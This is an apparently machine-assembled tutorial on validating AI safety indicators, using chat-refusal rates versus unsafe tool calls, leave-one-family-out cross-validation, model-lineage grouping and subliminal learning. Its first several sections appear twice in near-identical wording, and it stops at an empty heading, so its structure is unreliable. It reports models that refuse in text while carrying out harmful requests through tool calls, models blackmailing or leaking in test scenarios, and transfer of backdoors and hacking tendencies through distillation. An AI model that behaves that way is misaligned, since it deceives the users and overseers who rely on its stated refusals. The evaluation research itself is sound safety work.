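# Leave-one-family-out and stratified validation of AI safety indicators

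## What a safety indicator is and how one is checked against models

A safety indicator is a measurement of an AI model used to predict something about the model's safety that is harder to observe. Most indicators are benchmark scores, such as the share of dangerous requests that a chatbot declines. An indicator can also be a measurement from inside the network, such as the strength of an activation pattern that accompanies refusals. The safety property is the outcome that the indicator should predict. Measuring this property directly may be expensive, as with how often a model does damage when it runs unattended with access to real software, or impossible before the model is in use.

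Evidence for an indicator comes from a model panel, a set of models on which somebody has measured both the indicator and the property. If the models that score well on the indicator also do well on the property, that is some evidence for the indicator. The strength of this evidence depends heavily on which models are in the panel. Developers build language models from earlier ones and train them in similar ways, so a relation that holds among related models may not hold for unrelated ones.

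### A panel of five models

Refusal is a good example because it is easy to test. An evaluator sends the model a harmful request and checks whether it declines. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 68% rely on isolated single exchanges like this. An agent is a language model with access to tools, which are software functions that can, for example, place a trade or open a patient's record. Testing an agent is different because a harmful tool call does damage regardless of the text that accompanies it.

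In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave each of five models 384 harmful requests from finance, healthcare, education and law, once as plain chat and once with tools available. The indicator is the share of requests that the model refused in chat. The safety property is the share on which it made an unsafe tool call. Twenty fixed rules detect these calls; one type of rule flags a call that leaves the approval field empty or fills it with something like "skip_approval".

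| Model (developer) | Refused in chat | Unsafe tool call | Rank by refusal | Rank by safe tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B (Meta) | 76.0% | 28.9% | 1 | 3 |
| Qwen3-14B (Alibaba) | 75.3% | 54.4% | 2 | 5 |
| Command R 7B (Cohere) | 66.7% | 11.2% | 3 | 1 |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | 63.3% | 17.2% | 4 | 2 |
| Mistral-7B (Mistral AI) | 43.5% | 35.4% | 5 | 4 |

Gupta and colleagues call chat refusal a poor guide to tool-call safety. Part of their evidence is that 52% of the requests Qwen refused in chat led to an unsafe call once tools were available. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) reports the same kind of failure in six frontier models, including cases where the text declined a request while the tool calls carried it out. A refusal in chat therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will act safely on the same request when it has tools. Chat refusal could still work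 as an indicator across models if every model lost the same share of its refusals when it got tools, because the chat benchmark would still rank the models correctly. But the losses are very uneven, at 52% for Qwen and 10% for Command R, which makes the indicator less reliable for comparing models.

The definition of the property matters as much as the choice of indicator. Command R looks safest in the table largely because it seldom calls a tool. It did so on 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe, so it would be at the bottom if the property were the share of *calls* that are unsafe. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks for agents. Its score measures how much of the task the agent completed, so a model that attempts the harmful task and fails counts as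 safe.

### Validity belongs to a use

A refusal benchmark can only be called valid for a particular use of its scores. This principle is long established in educational testing, where three American professional associations have jointly published the field's reference work, *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, since 1966. A mathematics test may fairly measure what pupils have learned and still be a bad way to choose who enters an advanced course, so each use needs its own evidence. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies this argument to machine learning and adds that more general conclusions from a score need more evidence. The claim "this model refused 76% of these prompts" needs little beyond correct marking. "This model tends to refuse harmful requests" needs much more, and "this model will behave safely as an agent" needs data on agents.

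*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) tested the middle claim on HELM Safety, a public suite of safety benchmarks. Four of its datasets might plausibly measure a tendency to refuse. On three of them the average pass rate is between 0.92 and 0.94, which is too high for them to be much use in ranking models. The fourth, HarmBench, had usable variation across 81 models and 398 prompts. If a single tendency lay behind the answers, a statistical model that gives each AI model one ability should predict held-out answers about as well as one that gives it several. But the best one-ability version had a prediction error (log-loss, where lower is better) of 0.322, against 0.258 for a version with separate abilities for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text. A hundred of the 398 prompts are requests for copyrighted text,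 so about a quarter of the HarmBench score is of little use to someone worried about agents that move money.

Stewart and colleagues start from a stricter account of validity, in which a test is valid only if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause the differences in scores. An indicator can fail that standard and still predict well, as long as whatever drives its scores stays correlated with the property. But if we don't know what drives the scores, we can't tell which new models the correlation will hold in. That seems to me the practical reason to care about the stricter account.

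## What a safety indicator is and how one is checked against models

A safety indicator is a measurement of an AI model that people use to predict something about the model's safety that is harder to observe. Most indicators are benchmark scores, such as the share of dangerous requests that a chatbot declines. An indicator can also be a measurement from inside the network, such as the strength of an activation pattern that accompanies refusals. The outcome that an indicator is meant to predict is called the safety property. It may be expensive to measure, as with how often a model does damage when it runs unattended with access to real software, or impossible to measure before the model is in use.

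Researchers check an indicator against a model panel, a set of models on which both the indicator and the property it is meant to track have been measured. If the models that score well on the indicator also do well on the property, that is some evidence for the indicator. The strength of that evidence depends heavily on which models are in the panel. Developers build language models out of earlier ones and train them in similar ways, so a relation that holds among related models may not hold for an unrelated one.

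### A panel of five models

Refusal is a good example because it is easy to test. An evaluator sends the model a harmful request and checks whether it declines. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 68% rely on isolated single exchanges with the model. An agent is a language model with access to tools, which are software functions that can, for example, place a trade or open a patient's record. Testing an agent is different because a harmful tool call does damage regardless of the text that accompanies it.

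In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave each of five models 384 harmful requests from finance, healthcare, education and law, once as plain chat and once with tools available. The indicator is the share of requests that the model refused in chat. The safety property is the share on which it made an unsafe tool call. Twenty fixed rules detect unsafe calls. One type of rule flags a call that leaves the approval field empty or fills it with something like "skip_approval".

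| Model (developer) | Refused in chat | Unsafe tool call | Rank by refusal | Rank by safe tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B (Meta) | 76.0% | 28.9% | 1 | 3 |
| Qwen3-14B (Alibaba) | 75.3% | 54.4% | 2 | 5 |
| Command R 7B (Cohere) | 66.7% | 11.2% | 3 | 1 |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | 63.3% | 17.2% | 4 | 2 |
| Mistral-7B (Mistral AI) | 43.5% | 35.4% | 5 | 4 |

Gupta and colleagues call chat refusal a poor guide to tool-call safety. Of the requests that Qwen refused in chat, 52% led to an unsafe call once tools were available, compared with 10% for Command R. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, found the same kind of failure in six frontier models, including cases where a model declined a request in text while carrying it out through tool calls. These failures show that a refusal in chat doesn't guarantee a safe action, but they don't settle whether chat refusal works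 as an indicator across models. If every model lost the same share of its refusals when it got tools, the chat benchmark could still rank the models usefully. The large difference between Qwen's and Command R's losses is therefore a problem for the indicator.

The definition of the property matters as much as the choice of indicator. Command R looks safest in the table largely because it seldom calls a tool. It did so on 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe, so it would rank at the bottom if the property were the share of *calls* that are unsafe. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks for agents. The benchmark's score reflects how much of the task the agent completed, so a model that attempts the harmful task and fails counts as safe.

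### Validity belongs to a use

A refusal benchmark can be valid only for a particular use, and each use needs its own evidence. This principle is long established in educational testing, a field whose reference work, *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, three American professional associations have published jointly since 1966. A mathematics test may give a fair picture of what pupils have learned and still be a bad way to choose who enters an advanced course. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies the argument to machine learning and adds that more general conclusions from a score need more evidence. The claim "this model refused 76% of these prompts" needs little beyond correct marking. "This model tends to refuse harmful requests" needs a good deal more, and "this model will behave safely as an agent" needs data on agents.

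Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, tested the middle claim on HELM Safety, a public suite of safety benchmarks. Four of its datasets might plausibly measure a tendency to refuse. Three have average pass rates between 0.92 and 0.94, and a test that nearly every model passes can hardly rank models. The fourth, HarmBench, had usable variation across 81 models and 398 prompts. If a single tendency lay behind the answers, a statistical model that gives each AI model one ability should predict withheld answers about as well as one that gives it several. The best one-ability version did worse, with a prediction error (log-loss) of 0.322, against 0.258 for a version with separate abilities for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text. The copyright requests make up 100 of the 398 prompts, so about a quarter of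 the HarmBench score is of little use to someone worried about agents that move money.

Stewart and colleagues start from a stricter definition of validity, under which a test is valid only if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause the differences in scores. An indicator can fail this standard and still predict well, as long as whatever drives its scores stays correlated with the property being predicted. But without knowing what drives the scores, we can't know in which new models that correlation will hold.

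### Rank correlation and AUROC

Two yardsticks turn up again and again in this literature. Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, compares two orderings of the same models. Rank the *n* models on the indicator and on the property, take the difference *d* between each model's two ranks, and (if there are no ties) compute

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

ρ is +1 for identical orderings, −1 for exactly reversed orderings, and near 0 for unrelated orderings. In the five-model table, the differences in rank are 2, 3, 2, 2 and 1, their squares add up to 22, and ρ is −0.10. Gupta and colleagues do not report this coefficient, but it is consistent with their conclusion. In this panel, the order of refusal rates is almost no help in predicting the order of tool-call safety.

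Other pairs of measurements agree more closely. Wang and colleagues found ρ = +0.72 across 19 models between AgentHarm and a separate test of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. They first removed from both rankings whatever the models' scores on two knowledge exams could predict, so general ability, as measured by those exams, does not explain the agreement. But both tests score compliance with harmful requests, so some agreement was to be expected. In contrast, *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found almost no correlation (−0.032) across 21 models between how often a model refuses harmless requests and how often it complies with harmful ones, so frequent refusal of harmless requests did not indicate safety among those models. One of them, Airavata, refused 40.7% of the harmless requests and still complied with 11.7% of the harmful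 ones.

Ranking discards the size of the differences between models. Llama and Qwen differ by 0.7 percentage points in chat refusal, well inside the margin of error of about five points on each rate, but the formula counts this as a difference of one full rank.

When the property is a verdict, safe or unsafe, the usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe model gets a riskier score than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting half. A perfect indicator has an AUROC of 1 and a useless one 0.5. If a model counts as unsafe when it made unsafe calls on more than a quarter of the requests, then Qwen, Mistral and Llama are unsafe and Command R and Gemma are safe, which gives six unsafe–safe pairs. The unsafe model has the lower refusal rate in only two of them, so the AUROC is 0.33, which is worse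 than chance. With the same models and indicator but a cut-off of a third, Llama counts as safe, the indicator ranks four of the six pairs correctly, and the AUROC is 0.67.

The meaning of an AUROC depends on what it compares. Gupta and colleagues report AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.86 for an internal refusal signal, but these compare prompts within one model. They show that the signal helps predict which requests will end in an unsafe call, but they don't measure whether it can distinguish a safe model from an unsafe one.

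When a safety indicator is checked against models, each model counts as one observation. Cartagena and Teixeira collected 17,420 usable data points, but from six models, so a plot of indicator against property would have only six dots. More prompts, system instructions and repetitions would measure each model's rates more precisely, which helps because noisy rates can obscure a real relation, but they wouldn't add any dots. With so few, one model can decide the result. The correlation of −0.10 in the five-model table becomes −0.60 without Mistral and +0.40 without Qwen. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of ρ = −0.64 between AgentHarm safety and a test of recognising harmless agent behaviour across their first seven models, but +0.02 across 18. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets gave a correlation of 0.5 or stronger, either positive or negative.

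### Fitting a relation and predicting a new model

A correlation describes models for which both the indicator and the outcome have already been measured. An indicator is meant to predict the outcome for a model when only the indicator is available, which is a harder test.

The five-model panel shows how much harder it is to predict a model that was not used to fit the line. A straight line fitted to all five models, predicting unsafe calls from chat refusal, misses the true unsafe-call rates by 13 percentage points on average. That figure measures fit, because all five models helped to place the line. When Mistral is withheld, the models that refuse more among the remaining four tend to make more unsafe calls, and the line through those four gives Mistral an unsafe-call rate of minus 33%. The true rate is 35%. Withholding each of the five models in turn gives an average miss of 29 points.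 Ignoring the indicator and guessing the average rate of the other four models gives an average miss of 15 points.

This procedure is called cross-validation. The analyst divides the panel into parts, withholds one, fits the relation on the rest, tests it on the withheld part, and repeats until every part has been withheld once. Each round is called a fold. With one model per fold, as above, the design is leave-one-model-out. Cross-validation is meant to catch overfitting, where a fitted relation reflects chance patterns in the data used to fit it. Hornung, Nalenz and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating machine learning models in non-standard settings*, add two cautions from general statistics. Withholding single cases gives a more variable estimate than using larger folds over several random divisions. The results from different folds are also not independent, because the folds share most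 of their training data, and this makes accurate error bars hard to compute.

All five models in the example come from different developers, so none of the four remaining models was closely related to the withheld one. Larger panels usually include several models from the same family, and a withheld model is easier to predict when others from its family are in the training part. Leave-one-family-out validation therefore withholds the whole family together.

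### Partial indicators

A partial indicator tracks the safety property in only part of the model population, and a single figure for the whole panel can hide this. Suppose half of the safe models and half of the unsafe ones in a panel are type A, and the rest are type B. The indicator separates safe from unsafe perfectly among type A models (AUROC 1) but does no better than chance among type B models (AUROC 0.5). If the scores of both types are spread evenly over the same range, the indicator correctly ranks a safe and an unsafe model of different types three times in four, and the pooled AUROC is 0.75. That figure suggests a decent indicator for all the models and hides the difference between the two types.

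Published panels contain hints of the same thing. Wang and colleagues compared knowledge-exam scores with how reliably models avoided blackmail and leaking in fictional scenarios. The correlation was −0.45 in their original 21 models, meaning that more knowledgeable models tended to behave worse. It was +0.54 in six models they added later, +0.01 in another 13, and −0.16 in the pooled panel of 40. A correlation from six models is weak evidence, and chance could explain the difference between the original and pooled figures. Still, a reader who saw only the pooled figure would have no reason to suspect that the groups might differ.

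Internal readings may be especially prone to this. When Gupta and colleagues deleted the activation pattern associated with refusal, Command R, Mistral and Llama refused less, as theory would predict, but Qwen and Gemma refused more. Weak readings of the pattern were associated with unsafe calls in all five models, so the pattern predicted them within each model. But its causal role evidently differs between models, and the same reading may not mean the same thing in a sixth model.

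Whether a partial indicator is good enough, and what to withhold when testing it, both depend on whose models it has to cover. Hornung and colleagues conclude from a range of awkward data structures that the test data should reflect the new cases to which the fitted relation will apply. An auditor who screens the next version of a model already in the panel faces a different population from one who must judge the first release of an unknown laboratory. A result from withholding single models may serve the first auditor but mislead the second. Before choosing a design, the analyst therefore needs to establish which future models people will apply the indicator to.

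## What counts as one model family

Leaving out a whole family requires a rule for which models belong to it, and published work uses several. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) defines a family as a lineage of model versions with shared ancestry. *Sloth* (Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues, 2024) treats a release such as Llama 3 as a family. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) checks one result both by leaving out each company in turn and by keeping one model per release lineage. These rules group the same models differently, so "leave-one-family-out" can refer to quite different tests.

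For validation, a model family is a group of models that the analyst treats as one unit because they are related by developer, base weights or training history. A model's lineage is the chain of base models, fine-tunes and distillations it descends from. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher.

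### Five ways to group models

The simplest grouping is by developer, the organisation that released the model. It needs no technical information, and it accounts for practices a company applies to all its models, such as its policy on what they should refuse.

Grouping by base weights puts two models in the same family if one started from the other's weights, or if both started from the weights of the same third model. Weights are the numbers that a network learns in training.

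A release generation is the set of models that a developer publishes under one version name, such as Qwen2.5, usually in several sizes. These models are trained similarly but usually have separate weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) note in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that the 160-million- and 410-million-parameter versions of Pythia, an open research model, can't start from the same random weights because their networks have different shapes.

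Sharing an architecture, which includes the number and width of a network's layers, is weak evidence that two models are related. OpenLLaMA has the same architecture as Meta's Llama but was trained separately, so *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) uses it as a deliberately difficult unrelated case for its lineage detector.

The training recipe is the data and methods used to train the model. For safety indicators, the most important part is usually post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant and teaches it which requests to decline.

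Some of these groupings are nested. Each size belongs to one release and each release to one developer, so withholding a developer also withholds all its releases and sizes. Other groupings cross, because one recipe can be applied to base models from several developers, and many organisations can release models built on the same base weights. Withholding a group of one kind then leaves some models in the training part that are related to the withheld ones in another way.

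### Five models, three answers

DeepSeek's R1 release shows how much the choice matters. DeepSeek published R1, a reasoning model, with six smaller models that started from other companies' weights. It had fine-tuned the smaller models on 800,000 samples, using text that R1 generated. The table lists R1, two of the smaller models, and the models those two started from. The starting points come from DeepSeek's model card.

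| Model | Released by | Started from | Role in the distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Meta | Meta's own weights | None |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | DeepSeek | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Student |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Alibaba | Alibaba's own weights | None |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | DeepSeek | Qwen2.5-32B | Student |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3-Base | Teacher |

If we group the five models by the developer that released them, R1 and the two distilled students form one group, while Llama and Qwen each stand alone. If we group them by base weights, each student joins the model it started from, Llama or Qwen, and R1 stands alone. If either link is enough to join two models, all five form one group, because the students share a developer with R1 and base weights with Llama and Qwen.

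Grouping by developer and grouping by base weights each leave different related models in the training set. If an analyst groups by developer and withholds Llama-3.3-70B, the training set still includes a model initialized from its weights. If the analyst groups by base weights and withholds the two Llama models, the training set still includes R1, from which one of them was distilled, and the Qwen model that was also distilled from R1.

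The base-weight links also differ in strength. The Llama student started from an "Instruct" model, which Meta had already post-trained, so it may retain some of Meta's safety training. The Qwen student started from Qwen2.5-32B before Alibaba's instruction tuning. If the panel contains Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the version most people would test for refusals, the student shares that model's base weights but never received the training that taught the Instruct model to refuse.

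### Duplicates, sizes and community fine-tunes

Two entries in a panel can be the same model. Bruckner worked from the catalogue of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. The same weights often appear there as a rolling "latest" version, a dated snapshot, a free tier and several speed or reasoning settings. He excluded such duplicates, along with specialised and unstable models, which cut 342 entries to 165.

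A compressed copy of a model is nearly as close to the original as a renamed copy is. Bin Adil and Aamir compared Mistral-7B with a copy stored at roughly four bits per weight. The cosine similarity of the weights, which is 1 when two sets of numbers point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.998. It was 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. The analyst should count duplicates like these as one model before forming any groups. If a setting such as a reasoning mode changes behaviour enough to justify two entries, both belong in the same family under every definition.

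Different models can also share one name. Bruckner cites an audit by Gao and colleagues in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave outputs statistically incompatible with Meta's published weights. An analyst who measures the indicator through one service and the safety property through another may therefore be measuring two different models.

A study can group the different sizes and versions of one release one way to fit a relation and another way to choose which models to withhold for testing. Maia Polo and colleagues had 30 families counting a base model and its instruction-tuned version together, and 53 counting them separately. They fitted the two versions as separate families, each with its own baseline, but when they tested one version, they also removed the other from the training data.

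Successive model generations from one developer can differ a lot. Noël (2026), in *Spectral Archaeology*, measured how strongly the attention mechanism connects the words of a sentence in Microsoft's Phi models. On English sentences in the passive voice, connectivity collapsed in Phi-3 and Phi-3.5 but not in Phi-1.5, Phi-2 or Phi-4. Keeping all the Phi models in one group prevents leakage, but an indicator based on a model's internals could still work on Phi-3 and fail on Phi-4.

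Community fine-tunes are the clearest case against grouping by developer alone. A hobbyist's version of Llama has a new publisher but almost the same weights, so grouping by developer would count it as independent of Llama. The origin of such a model is also often hard to trace. Bin Adil and Aamir report that Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, hosts about 2.9 million repositories, and they cite a count by Horwitz and colleagues in which more than 60% of models had no documented parent. Some community models are merges, which combine the weights of several others. The parents are usually fine-tunes of the same base, so a merge tends to stay within one base-weight family but combine work from several publishers.

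### Distillation and subliminal learning

Whether a model distilled from another laboratory's outputs belongs to the same family as its teacher depends on the purpose of the grouping. The benchmark in *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) counts the two as unrelated because the student inherits no weights. That definition is sensible for detecting copied weights but poor for validating a safety indicator, because distillation passes on the teacher's behaviour, which is why developers use it.

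A student model can still pick up a teacher's trait after the visible behaviour has been removed from the teacher's outputs. Cloud and colleagues showed this in 2025 and named the effect subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes their experiment. A teacher model is instructed to love cats and then continues lists of random numbers. A filter discards any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. A student fine-tuned on the remaining lists becomes more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and for some animals in Qwen2.5-7B.

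According to *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), Cloud and colleagues found that traits pass from teacher to student through number lists largely when the two share a base model. In the paper's own comparison, a Qwen student and a Llama student trained on a million number sequences written by a Qwen2.5-7B teacher. The Qwen student then named the cat in 57 to 80% of its answers, depending on the training settings. The Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training. Each setting had only one run, but smaller repeats showed the same gap.

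That result favours grouping by base weights. Tang and colleagues complicate this conclusion by varying what the teacher and student had in common. They counted how often a student favoured the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did. The control students had trained on numbers from an unbiased model. By chance, this would rarely happen in more than about 4% of runs.

| Teacher and student | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
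|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same random starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

A shared base makes transfer far stronger, but transfer can happen without one. The advantage of a shared base can also disappear when the student learns from richer information. In a second set of experiments, the student wrote the text and the teacher supplied its probabilities for every next word. The preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and in 13 of the 30 the teacher with a different base transmitted more of it than a teacher built from the student's own base.

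Whether a trait passes between models also depends on the kind of text. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites work by Aden-Ali and colleagues in which ordinary language carried a trait across architectures. They suspect that most of Cloud and colleagues' attempts between different models failed because the text was number lists. R1's students learned from ordinary written reasoning, so their different base weights are weak evidence that they are independent of R1.

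It isn't clear how often any of this happens in practice. Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of the whole network. In their experiments it disappeared under full fine-tuning and usually faded when the system prompt changed between training and testing. Tang and colleagues did observe it under full fine-tuning, though in a model of only 160 million parameters. Most of the evidence concerns favourite animals, but *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports transfer of a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers) and of a tendency to hack in an agent task. It also reports that the effect is sensitive to the exact set-up.

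Shared synthetic data is a weaker version of the same tie. Two laboratories that train on text from the same third model share a teacher, even if neither knows about the other. Developers can't always rule this out. In an answer reproduced in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, DeepSeek states that DeepSeek-V3-Base used only plain web pages and e-books and no synthetic data, but web pages can contain text that other models wrote. Treating every such exposure as a family tie would probably join most of a modern panel into one group. A workable compromise is to count deliberate distillation, such as DeepSeek's use of R1's outputs, as a family tie and to treat incidental exposure through the web as background that nearly all recent models share.

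### Inferring lineage from weights or outputs

When developers don't disclose a model's ancestry, an analyst can try to infer it. This works well when the weights are published, because fine-tuning changes them only slightly. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool compares a small sample of a model's weights with a database of known base models. They tested it on 15 models whose developers had documented their parentage, using eight candidate bases. It identified the correct parent for all 13 models that had one among the candidates, with no false matches among the 107 unrelated pairs. The test was small, and 13 successes out of 13 are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 80%. The tool also can't detect distillation, which leaves no trace of the teacher's weights.

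Closed models can be compared only by their outputs, and the error rates are much higher. Bruckner asked 165 models for one-word answers to trivial requests, such as naming a random number between 1 and 100. Models differ in which answers they give most often, so the pattern of answers works as a fingerprint. Assigning each model to the family of the model with the most similar answers was correct 59.5% of the time, against 18.4% by chance. A narrower test, of whether two sets of answers came from the same model, had an equal error rate of 7.3%, meaning that at one threshold it rejects 7.3% of true matches and accepts 7.3% of false ones. A panel of 40 different models contains 780 pairs, so at that rate the test would mistake about 57 pairs for duplicates.

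Output methods are therefore better for finding pairs to investigate than for establishing their ancestry. *TokenPrint* (2026) proposes this use for its own output fingerprint. The comparison in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) shows that many such methods can't tell parent from child, but this hardly matters for validation, because the analyst has to keep the two models in the same group whichever came first.

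An analyst can also act on weaker evidence than an investigator. In 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between layer-by-layer weight statistics of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, where unrelated models typically give 0.3 to 0.7. Huawei denied that its model derived from Qwen. Bin Adil and Aamir regard a false accusation as their tool's worst failure, so they set its threshold high and leave matches with a probability between 0.5 and 0.9 unresolved. In validation, wrongly separating two models is the worse error because it can make a useless indicator look good, while wrongly joining them loses some training data and perhaps a fold. It therefore makes sense to put Pangu and Qwen in one family without taking a position on the dispute.

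### Choosing a grouping

Once the analyst knows which future models the indicator is for, each withheld model should have the same kinds of relatives in the training part as those future models will have in the panel. The analyst removes relatives of any other kind from the training part.

| Future model | Relatives it will have in the panel | What to withhold with each test model |
|---|---|---|
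| Next release from a developer already in the panel | The developer's earlier releases | Its own release and any later ones |
| New fine-tune of a well-known base model | The base model and other fine-tunes of it | Duplicates and models by the same fine-tuner |
| New laboratory's model, distilled from a known teacher | The teacher and its other students | Models that share its developer or base weights |
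| First model from a new laboratory, trained independently | None that anyone knows of | Models that share its developer, base weights or teacher |

To apply the table, the analyst records each model's developer, release, starting weights and known teachers, with the evidence for each entry, and then merges duplicates. Maia Polo and colleagues followed a rule similar to the table's first row. They did not test their method on Llama 2 when Llama 3 was in the training data, which avoids predicting an older model from its successor.

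If the groups are too narrow, related models end up in both the training and test folds, and an indicator can succeed merely by recognising families. Bruckner's random-number test is an example. The numbers a model favours when asked for a random one have no plausible bearing on whether it will misuse a tool, but the pattern of answers often identifies its family. If families differ in safety, an analyst could predict a withheld model's safety by finding the training model with the most similar answers and copying its score. Favourite numbers could then be mistaken for a safety indicator. Withholding the whole family removes the siblings whose scores make this possible.

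Groups that are too broad leave too few folds, and so too few independent tests. In the five-model example, joining models by either link puts all five in one family, and withholding it leaves nothing to train on. One remedy is to remove only the direct relatives of each test model, without following the links any further. Llama-3.3-70B has one direct relative, the student that started from its weights, so removing that student leaves R1 and the two Qwen models for training. The same rule leaves three training models when testing Qwen2.5-32B, two when testing R1, and only one when testing either student. The students are related to almost everything else in the panel, so it contains very little independent evidence about them.

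## Leave-one-family-out validation: the procedure and what it estimates

Leave-one-family-out validation measures how well an indicator predicts the safety property in a family of models that was not used to build the prediction rule. The arithmetic is simple, but fully excluding the withheld family is harder, because it can influence the result through choices the analyst makes before fitting anything.

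### The procedure

The analyst begins with a panel on which both the indicator and the safety property are known for every model.

1. Fix the grouping into families, the type of prediction rule and the measure of error.
2. Withhold every model of one family.
3. Using only the other families, choose among candidate indicators, rescale them, fit the relation and set any threshold.
4. Apply the finished rule to the withheld models' indicator values and record the predictions.
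5. Compare the predictions with the withheld models' true outcomes.
6. Return the family to the panel, withhold the next one, and continue until every family has had its turn.
7. Report the error for each family as well as an average, next to the error of a baseline that ignores the indicator.

Step 4 uses the withheld family's indicator values but not its safety outcomes, just as in real use.

Let *G* be the number of families, *n*<sub>g</sub> the number of models in family *g*, *x*<sub>i</sub> and *y*<sub>i</sub> the indicator and outcome of model *i*, and *f*<sub>−g</sub> the rule fitted without family *g*. If every family counts equally, the mean absolute error is

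(1/*G*) Σ<sub>g</sub> (1/*n*<sub>g</sub>) Σ<sub>i in g</sub> |*y*<sub>i</sub> − *f*<sub>−g</sub>(*x*<sub>i</sub>)|.

Counting every model equally instead would give large families more influence.

This figure estimates the average error the whole procedure would make if it were fitted to *G* − 1 families and tested on another family of the same general kind. It does not directly estimate the error of the published rule, which is fitted to all *G* families, whereas each fold fits a different rule to *G* − 1. Hornung and colleagues make this distinction for cross-validation in general, which they consider better suited to estimating how well a fitting procedure works on average than how well one fitted rule works. Because the published rule is fitted to more data than the rule in any fold, the estimate tends to overstate that rule's error slightly. With four families, the overstatement may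 be larger, because each fold leaves out a quarter of them.

Some measures of error suit this design poorly. AUROC can't be computed for a family whose models are all safe or all unsafe, and a rank correlation within a family of three models is almost uninformative. The analyst can pool the predictions from all folds before computing either measure, but this compares scores from rules fitted to different data. Absolute error has neither problem, so the example below uses it.

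### Twelve invented models

Suppose a panel has four families of three models each, and every model within a family has the same rate of unsafe behaviour. A nearest-neighbour rule predicts a model's unsafe rate using the rate of the training model with the closest indicator value, or the average rate if two are equally close.

| Family | Indicator values | True unsafe rate | Predictions with one model withheld | Predictions with the family withheld | Mean error with the family withheld | Error of the baseline |
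|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 0.10 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| B | 5, 6, 7 | 0.60 | 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| C | 9, 10, 11 | 0.20 | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.60, 0.65, 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| D | 13, 14, 15 | 0.70 | 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

If we withhold one model, its nearest neighbour is always from the same family and has the same unsafe rate, so the error is zero for all twelve models. If we withhold a whole family, the nearest neighbour has to come from another family. For instance, the model with indicator value 6 is equally far from the models at 3 (family A, rate 0.10) and 9 (family C, rate 0.20), so the rule averages their rates and predicts 0.15, but its true rate is 0.60. The mean absolute error over the four families is 0.475.

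The baseline in the last column ignores the indicator and predicts the mean of the other three families, with an average error of 0.333. The indicator does worse than this baseline under leave-one-family-out validation, even though it looks perfect under the other design.

Nearest neighbour is an extreme choice because it relies entirely on the closest models, but fitting a straight line gives a milder reversal of the same kind. With single models withheld, the line has a mean error of 0.21, compared with 0.27 for a baseline that predicts the mean of the other eleven models, so the indicator seems to help. With families withheld, the line's error is 0.344, slightly worse than the baseline's 0.333. The rank correlation across the twelve models is 0.78, which would look respectable if published.

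The zero error is calculated correctly. A thirteenth model from family C with an indicator value of 10.5 would probably have an unsafe rate near 0.20, and the rule would predict it well. But the rule has learned where each family falls on the indicator's scale, which doesn't help it predict unsafe rates for a fifth family.

### How the withheld family leaks into the fit

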